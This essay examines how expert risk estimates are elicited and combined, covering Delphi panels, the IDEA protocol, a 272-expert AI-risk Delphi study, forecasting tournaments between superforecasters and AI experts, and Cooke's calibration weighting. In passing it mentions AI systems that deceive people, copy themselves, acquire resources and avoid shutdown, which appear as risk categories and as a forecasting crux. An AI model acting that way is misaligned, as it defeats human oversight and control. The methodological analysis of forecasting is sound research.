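Suppose five panellists put the chance of some disaster at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. After seeing a summary of the answers, each moves halfway towards the median of 10%, only because that is what other people seem to think. The new answers are 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. After two more rounds like this, everybody is between 9% and about 16%. The organisers can report strong agreement, even though the median has not moved and the panel has no new information about the disaster.

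Now suppose the two panellists who said 30% and 60% are the only ones who have studied the problem. They keep their answers and explain their reasons, which persuades the other three to raise theirs to 15%, 20% and 25%. The median rises from 10% to 25%. Delphi is supposed to work this way, with less informed panellists moving toward the better informed. But stubborn people also keep their answers, and on a question about extinction nobody can check whether the panellists who held firm were well informed or just stubborn.

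Estimates on a Delphi panel can converge because panellists are persuaded by each other's reasons or because they defer to the majority, and the spread shrinks in both cases. Organisers can at least publish every round, with the reasons people gave for moving. They can also include some calibration questions with known answers and check whether the panellists who held firm on those were more accurate. They should also check who left, because if panellists with unusual views get tired of defending them and drop out, the panel converges without anyone changing their mind.

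Experts in one field may also start with the same mistake because they have read the same papers. More rounds won't fix it, and the narrower range of final estimates makes it look more trustworthy.

### The IDEA protocol

Some of these problems come from aiming for consensus, and others from forbidding conversation. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) does not aim for consensus and lets experts talk to each other. Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and others developed it in Australia, largely through work on ecology and biosecurity.

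Each expert first researches the question and makes a private estimate. The facilitator then shows everyone the estimates, usually under code names, and the group discusses them by email, by phone or in person. The facilitator asks for arguments on both sides and checks whether everyone understands the question in the same way. Each expert then makes a second and final private estimate. An analyst combines these final estimates, usually by averaging them.

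The experts do not have to agree. An expert can hear a prominent colleague argue for a different estimate and still keep their own. Any remaining disagreement becomes part of the result, so the facilitator has no reason to continue until it disappears.

Discussion is particularly good at clearing up misunderstandings. In the nuclear waste study, another panellist could have asked the expert with the tenfold discrepancy about guards at the site. A Delphi panel might have caught the problem too, but only if the expert had mentioned the guards in writing and the facilitator had passed it on. However, discussion also gives loud people their influence back. The private second estimate limits the damage, but panellists can still be persuaded by confidence alone.

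IDEA also asks for numbers in an unusual way. For a quantity, each expert answers four questions, in this order:

1. What is the lowest the true value could plausibly be?
2. What is the highest it could plausibly be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Starting with the extremes makes people think about how things could turn out unusually before they settle on a favourite number. The experts also choose their own confidence instead of having to produce, say, a 90% range, which most people find difficult. But the answers then come with different confidence levels, so the analyst has to put them on the same scale. If an expert gives a lowest value $L$, a highest value $U$, a best guess $B$ and a confidence $C$, and the analyst wants ranges at confidence $S$, the usual adjustment is

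$$L' = B - (B - L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U - B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Suppose the plumber in the kitchen example says the pipes will take at least 5 days and at most 12, with a best guess of 7, and is 60% confident in that range. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies each bound's distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 4 to 14.5 days. This method is crude because real uncertainty need not grow in proportion to the confidence level.

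The format seems to reduce overconfidence. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested it on specialists in public health and ecology. After adjustment to 80% confidence, their ranges contained the true value about 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies with other formats. In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the whole protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 people in eight groups estimating 14 quantities. The group averages almost always beat the individual estimates, and the second estimates improved on the first.

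The probability of a single event needs a different format, because the event will either happen or not, and neither outcome reveals a true percentage against which to score an expert's range. IDEA therefore drops the question about confidence and asks for the lowest plausible probability, the highest and a best estimate. An epidemiologist might say that an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but that anything from 0.01% to 20% seems defensible, which is much more informative than 1% alone. Researchers have since used the protocol in models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, where the quantities are easier to determine.

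### A Delphi panel of 272 AI experts

Alexander Saeri of MIT and the University of Queensland and four colleagues ran the panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to suggest others. They also recruited through their professional networks and a public self-nomination form. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications or policy documents on AI risk. Of the 826 people invited from the database or on a participant's suggestion, 163 (20%) took part, so about 100 of the 272 participants probably came through the form or the networks.

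The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Only nine people reported working at a frontier AI company.

The three rounds took place online in September, October and November 2025. The questions covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and panellists rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the earlier answers and other people's anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. Of the panellists, 214 (79%) finished all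 three rounds.

Here are the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for the five risks that the panel judged most severe, together with AI misalignment, which is the closest to the usual story of extinction:

| Risk | Experts who claimed to know it | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
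| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems can, for example, develop weapons, deceive people, break into computers or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned systems or accidents. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10% or more. With pragmatic measures, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 remained at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues point out that the highest estimates may have fallen furthest partly because they had the most room to fall. They also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so different panellists probably imagined different policies.

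The paper gives no figure for how far the catastrophe estimates moved between rounds, which is a surprising omission for a Delphi study. Without one, readers cannot tell whether three rounds produced a better answer than one. The published comments give only hints. One panellist raised several scores after reading that severe disasters could follow from companies cutting corners in a race, while others wrote that they stood by their numbers. The organisers have published their data, and a comparison of the rounds would be a useful addition.

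The study defined consensus for some questions, such as who is responsible for each risk, but not for the probabilities of catastrophe. This was reasonable because the study aimed to preserve disagreement, and it reports that experts disagreed sharply about those probabilities. The 21.5% is therefore an average of conflicting views, not a figure the panel agreed on. The median may be much lower, as it was in the 2023 survey of AI authors.

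The published example of feedback has a summary labelled as AI-generated above the panellists' own comments, so a language model did part of the facilitator's job. This is a practical way to handle hundreds of comments, but someone should test whether such summaries leave out minority arguments.

### What the panel's percentages mean

The 10% and 20% figures are less alarming than they would be if "catastrophic" meant only more than a million deaths. An outcome also counted if it caused more than $100 billion in financial losses or one of several less tangible harms, such as a global loss of privacy. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, while US government agencies typically use more than $10 million. The financial threshold is therefore far easier to reach.

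Some panellists thought the world had already reached the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion in economic damage. One wrote that cyberattacks do more damage than that each year, and another said much the same about scams. A third noted that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year losing their jobs for one year would count as a catastrophe, even in a future that turned out well for nearly everyone. During testing, the organisers had raised the threshold from $10 billion because existing damage was already above that. This left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panellist asked where losses of that size should go.

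These people were answering a different question from someone imagining an engineered plague. The clairvoyant test would have revealed the problem, and so would a discussion after the first round, where someone could have asked whether existing losses count. The Delphi panellists could read each other's complaints about the threshold, but the definition stayed the same.

The answer format may also have raised the numbers. Psychologists have found that people who divide points among several boxes tend towards equal shares. With five boxes, an equal share is 20%, very close to the highest figures in the study. Most of the risks came out well below 20%, so the panellists didn't just spread their points evenly, but the effect could easily turn a real belief of 1% into an answer of 5%. It might explain why the panel still gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of catastrophe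 after pragmatic measures, a figure that is hard to take at face value.

The panellists also decided for themselves what they were experts in. This practice is nearly as old as Delphi. In *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) used people's ratings of their own competence to compute a consensus. In the 2026 study, the number who claimed to know a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The claims average more than eight areas per person. A few people may know eight of these subjects well, but the typical panellist probably does not. Nobody checked whether those who rated AI-made weapons had any background in virology or explosives. The study covers many subjects, but its panel comes mostly from one professional community, people who work on AI risk.

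That community is probably more worried about AI risk than most, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. People who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and people often choose to study a danger because they think it is serious. Letting each expert rate only familiar risks could therefore make the answers better informed but also bias them upwards. The organisers could have measured this bias by having a random part of the panel rate risks outside their specialities.

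No one tested the panellists' calibration either. The paper acknowledges that they are not forecasters with a track record, and that domain experts often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The last round ended in November 2025 and the paper came out in June 2026, so the organisers could have asked a few questions about events in between and checked the answers before publishing. The 95% intervals show roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they don't measure calibration and would be just as narrow if the whole panel were wrong by a factor of ten.

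Saeri and colleagues defend the numbers as within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. Their example is a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, but its death threshold is a thousand times lower than theirs. A forecasting tournament with a threshold of 800 million deaths got probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Neither is a fair comparison, because the thresholds differ so much.

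A footnote in the paper describes its figures as summaries of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless compares them with regulators' limits on tolerable risk. Dam regulators, for instance, apply such limits to estimates that engineers derive from records of floods and failures. The panel's worry is a good reason to investigate these risks, but it can't show that any of them has crossed a regulatory limit.

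The 24 probabilities cannot be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the panel's 24 risks overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate. The panel never estimated this joint probability, and the paper warns against inferring it. Some risks do overlap. For example, an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly causes of other disasters, so they would come early in a causal chain and make the later steps more likely. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it leads to racing and unsafe deployment.

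Calculating the probability of extinction from these figures also requires the second factor in Baum's formula, here the share of such catastrophes that would go on to kill everyone. The panel did not address this. If the share is one in twenty, the 21.5% implies an extinction risk of about 1% over five years; if it is one in a thousand, the risk is about 0.02%.

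## Whether argument between experts and forecasters narrows the gap

Most panellists in the 2025 Delphi study came from one professional community. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice run a harder test, bringing together people whose estimates of AI risk were very far apart and having them try to persuade each other. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they started.

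### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers for the institute. About half were superforecasters and half were experts in fields related to existential risk. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts and refined them in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. They could not wait until 2100 to check long-range forecasts, so they rewarded these according to how well people predicted each other's answers.

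Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

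People sometimes quote 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.

The AI experts' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. So the groups seem to disagree partly about timing, although the superforecasters' 2030 median of one in a million is hard to take literally. Timing doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In a survey after the tournament, participants assumed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

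Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the forecasters had materially changed the other group's views. Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

When the institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that discussing them for a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough for anyone to absorb them. The institute had already run a smaller, more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023, which helps to test that complaint. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an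 adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

The project had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended or approved many of this second group. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

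The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics could also question AI risk experts in three seminars.

All participants estimated the chance that AI causes an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

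| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of the political response to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and regulators and the public were starting to pay attention. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

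### How the organisers found and scored cruxes

In this project, a crux is a question that will be answered by about 2030 and whose answer would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then had participants spend about an hour on each of the four most promising.

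For each crux $C$, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe $U$ would be if it did. Their probability of catastrophe if the crux did not happen follows from those numbers and their original estimate:

$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}$$

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives Karger's rough figures for the sceptics. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. By the formula, the absence of such a finding, which they thought far more likely, would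 lower their probability only to about 0.09%.

Rosenberg and colleagues define a question's value of information as the average size of such changes, weighted by how likely each answer is. The METR question has a low value of information for the sceptics, though they would take a positive result seriously. A second measure, the value of discrimination, is the average change in the gap between two people's forecasts. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the METR question would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%, and no other crux would narrow it more.

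This number is so small partly because a consistent forecaster's average future estimate equals the present one, since anyone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now. Suppose two people think a crux equally likely, and the same person will be the more worried one whatever the answer. If one answer narrows the gap between them, the other must widen it enough to keep the average gap the same. A crux can therefore narrow such a gap on average only if the two disagree about how likely it is. The METR question probably did well for this reason, since the sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely, while years of tests that found nothing would reassure the concerned group.

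The organisers also scored each crux on its own. Several surprises together might close much more of the gap, but nobody estimated that.

The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were mainly about alignment research, and a war between major powers also ranked high. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic growth, a common subject in arguments about AI, was a weak crux. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be herd behaviour, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would see a peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence.

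Better cruxes may exist. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions, which were about nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

Despite their different headline estimates, the two groups made similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

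Four disagreements remained: how soon AI will be far more capable than humans at everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will still be difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond.

The third can be roughly separated from the rest. Participants also estimated the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were 1% for sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. Dividing the final medians for existential catastrophe by these figures suggests that the sceptics thought about one in eight such disasters would lead to existential catastrophe, against five in eight for the concerned group. The 170-fold gap then consists of a 32-fold disagreement about whether the mass killing happens and a fivefold one about whether it leads to existential catastrophe. This is only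 a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians need not equal the median of individual ratios. In the tournament, where the threshold was 10% of humanity, the same calculation gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, so the two groups barely disagreed on this point.

The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a thousand-year horizon. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the outcomes are so broad and nobody knows much about the year 3000. But it does show that many sceptics did not dismiss the danger, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

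For some decisions the remaining gap may not matter much. When tournament participants divided an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. A government could use either group's estimate to decide whether the risk deserves more research, but not to decide whether to delay a profitable technology by ten years.

### Too little argument, or a different outlook

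The simplest explanation for the lack of movement is that people had too little time or too little to gain. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* give this some support. One reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalls that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details were hard to remember. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads.

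But the 2023 participants barely changed their views, even though they had calls, moderators and plenty of hours, and could summarise each other's arguments well. In the interview, Karger says there is no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours. That is fair, although nobody has tried it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary did point out one gap in their understanding. The concerned group's list of arguments began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary left this out. Only one participant makes the argument in the report, but it mirrors the sceptics' own point that extinction requires many things to go wrong, so it deserved an answer.

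The projects provide less evidence about the effect of rewarding accuracy. The 2023 participants earned an hourly wage, and nobody in either project could earn more by being right about 2100. Karger and colleagues suspect that this matters, because people may look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long range, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate is harder to explain in other ways, but the pattern of forecasts is weak evidence, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable would forecast the same way.

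Even scientists who can run experiments together normally resist changing their minds to some extent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The other explanation is that the two sides reason differently about unprecedented events. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. No forecast about 2030 can show which of these precedents is the right one to use. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first.

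Two findings from the tournament fit this explanation. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests a general view of how fragile the world is. And superforecasters and experts often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. (They also proved about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their records don't show whom to trust.)

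A difference in outlook seems the better explanation, but that difference could partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Nobody has checked whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. One commenter suggests they may rely on theory here simply because anyone who predicts a break with history has to.

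### What changed by 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters looks much smaller on this panel. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between the two groups and no systematic differences between disciplines.

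The experts and superforecasters have since moved closer still. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half the gap in nine months. Both groups now give an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

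The 2023 participants already agreed that powerful AI was coming, so disagreement about AI's impact was not the main reason for the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the most relevant figures and uses the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, which is 10% of humanity dying within five years. The median expert put the chance of such an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The published summary gives no superforecaster median for this question, so it doesn't show whether the old gap has closed. On a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, at 70% against 62%.

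The experts' 10% is also below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, without assuming rapid progress. The samples differ, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. More likely, the 2022 gap depended heavily on which experts agreed to spend months discussing catastrophic risks.

### Consequences for panels divided by discipline

If the gap comes from a general outlook, dividing the question among disciplines may reproduce the gap in every panel. Some epidemiologists would be more worried than others, as some computer scientists are, and would give higher probabilities for every link. The lack of systematic differences between disciplines supports this, as does the finding in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) that disagreement between individual experts makes up about half of the total variation in forecasts. But those panellists answered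 broad questions about AI, and might agree more on questions from their own field.

Specialist panels should help if the gap comes from facts that one side doesn't know, as some of it probably does. One sceptic, forecasting the price of computing power, admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". Epidemiologists and demographers also know things that neither side did about whether an epidemic could reach everyone and whether the survivors could recover. By the rough calculation above, though, those two questions account for only a factor of five in the 170-fold gap. Most of the disagreement is about what goals AI systems will have and whether people will stop them, and it is much less clear who the specialists on those questions are.

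Organisers can check whether panellists' general outlook affects their answers. Before the elicitation starts, every panellist could estimate the probability of a few dangers unrelated to AI or to the panel's subject, such as nuclear war. If those who give high estimates for these dangers also give high estimates for their own link, the answers probably reflect outlook as well as expertise. The organisers should then publish separate results for the more worried and less worried halves of the panel. Without this pattern, the specialists are more likely to be disagreeing about the evidence.

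Extra rounds of debate are unlikely to narrow the gap much. The concerned participants in 2023 said that two months of news had influenced them more than the sceptics had. It would be more useful to ask each panellist for two estimates, one assuming that testers find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown and one assuming that they don't. Analysts could then update the result when the evidence comes in, without having to persuade anyone.

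## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by tested calibration

Roger Cooke's classical model is a method for deciding how much weight to give each expert's answer when experts still disagree after months of argument. Experts first answer questions from their own field that the analyst can check. The better they do, the more weight they get on the questions nobody can check. The name refers to classical hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics from which Cooke took the main score. Scientists relied on the method during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995, and the World Health Organization used it for estimates about food-borne disease.

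### From percentiles to weights

For every question, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The calibration questions and the target questions take the same form, and organisers may mix them together. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that nobody on the panel should know the answer to a calibration question, but a good expert should be able to put it within a fairly narrow range. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15 if the experts have a full day and no more than 35 target questions.

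The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares of true answers in these intervals, from lowest to highest, are $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. After $M$ calibration questions, the analyst counts the shares $s$ of true answers that actually fell in each interval and measures how far they are from $p$:

$$2M\,I(s,p) = 2M\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

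$I(s,p)$ is the relative information of $s$ with respect to $p$. It is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. An interval that caught no answers adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's percentiles are accurate and the questions are independent, the whole statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the expert's. This probability is the calibration score. It is a p-value, and a higher one indicates better calibration. A score below 0.05 means that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly less than 5% of the time.

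An expert could pass this test by giving enormous ranges, so the analyst also computes an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the lowest 5th percentile and the highest 95th percentile that anyone on the panel gave, stretches the range to include the true answer if necessary, and adds 10% at each end. Somebody who knew nothing might spread their probability evenly over this range. The information score measures how far the expert's distribution departs from that:

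$$\text{Inf} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the fraction of the range that the expert's interval $k$ covers, and the analyst averages the result over all the calibration questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Answers with a much wider spread, such as 15, 17 and 75, can also score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. Among 322 experts in older studies, the scores ran from 0.25 to 3.81.

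The weight of expert $i$ is proportional to the product of the two scores:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{Cal}_i \times \text{Inf}_i}{\sum_j \text{Cal}_j \times \text{Inf}_j}$$

The formula applies only to experts whose calibration score reaches a cutoff $\alpha$, and the rest get zero weight. Calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands while information scores differ by a factor of a few, so an expert whose ranges keep missing the true values cannot make up for it by giving narrow ranges. The cutoff is there so that, in theory, experts get their highest long-run score by stating their honest beliefs.

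Analysts usually choose the cutoff by trying each expert's calibration score in turn, scoring the resulting combination on the calibration questions as a "virtual expert", and keeping the version that scores best. They can also use item weights, which are based on a separate information score for each question, so that an expert gets more weight on questions where their answer is more informative.

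The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can give absurd results, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) point out in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged percentiles run from 5 to 6, a range that both experts think almost certainly doesn't contain the answer.

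### A worked example

Suppose the couple with the unfinished kitchen test three plumbers on ten old jobs. This table shows the share of true durations that fell in each of a plumber's four intervals. The information scores are invented, and the cutoff is 0.05.

| Plumber | Shares | Statistic | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 45% |
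| B | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.98 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.51 | 55% |
| C | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 15.01 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

For plumber A, the statistic is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2), or 0.89, and chance produces a mismatch at least that large 83% of the time. A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect match would require half a job in each 5% tail. Plumber C's ranges should have missed one job in ten but missed six. Hanea and Nane put the score for this pattern at around 0.01, but the formula gives 0.0018. B gets slightly more weight than A because B's answers are more informative.

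Now the plumbers estimate how long the pipes in the new kitchen will take:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber A | 3 days | 9 days | 24 days |
| Plumber B | 5 days | 8 days | 14 days |
| Plumber C | 18 days | 20 days | 22 days |
| Equal weights | 4 days | 13 days | 23 days |
| Performance weights | 3 days | 8 days | 23 days |

C's confident answer moves the median by more than four days with equal weights. Performance weights remove that effect, so the couple can be a bit more hopeful about their party.

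The difference between A and B shows how crude the calibration score is. Hanea and Nane constructed the two patterns from identical 90% ranges. The second expert's answers differ only in four medians, each of which equals the true value. An exact hit counts as falling below the median, so two of the true answers move into a different interval and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not attach much importance to differences between scores above 0.05. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so an expert with four exact medians still loses about half the weight.

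An expert can also lose calibration score by having too many true answers fall inside their ranges. If all ten true answers fall inside a plumber's 90% ranges, five on each side of the median, the score is only 0.55. A plumber who was sure of all ten answers could raise it to 0.83 by deliberately giving ranges that miss two of them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asks whether the weighting gives experts a reason to report honestly on each question. On a short test, it clearly doesn't always. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) answers that rewarding individual answers is a different goal from getting an accurate and informative combination. In practice, few experts could cheat this way, since they would have to know the answers.

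### How experts and their combinations have scored

Most experts fail the calibration test. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 professional studies carried out after 2006, in which 530 experts answered a total of 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, as did 73% of those in the older studies that Hanea and Nane examined. These experts were answering questions about their own subjects, so there is little reason to assume an untested panel on AI would do better.

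In the 33 panels compared in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke 2017), the best calibration score on a panel was typically 890,000 times as high as the worst. This ratio exaggerates how much the experts differ, because the scores are p-values and a few extra misses are enough to make a p-value tiny. But it explains why performance weights often ignore most of a panel.

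Combining the experts' distributions with equal weights solves much of the problem. By Colson and Cooke's figures, the equally weighted combination had a calibration score below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies. Overconfident experts tend to be wrong in different directions, so the average of their distributions is wide enough to cover most of the true values.

To test whether performance weights improve on equal weights, an analyst has to compute them from some questions and score the result on others. Target questions would be the best test, but their answers are rarely known in time, so researchers split the calibration questions instead. Cooke and colleagues computed the weights from about 80% of each panel's calibration questions, scored the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten calibration questions,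 there are 45 splits with two test questions each.

Performance weighting had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would come up less than once in five million tries. Colson and Cooke had earlier found 26 wins in 33 studies. The 49 studies include those 33, so performance weighting apparently won all 16 added later, unless some of the older results changed. At the earlier success rate, that would happen about 2% of the time, so the newer studies may have been better designed, or the extra wins may have been luck.

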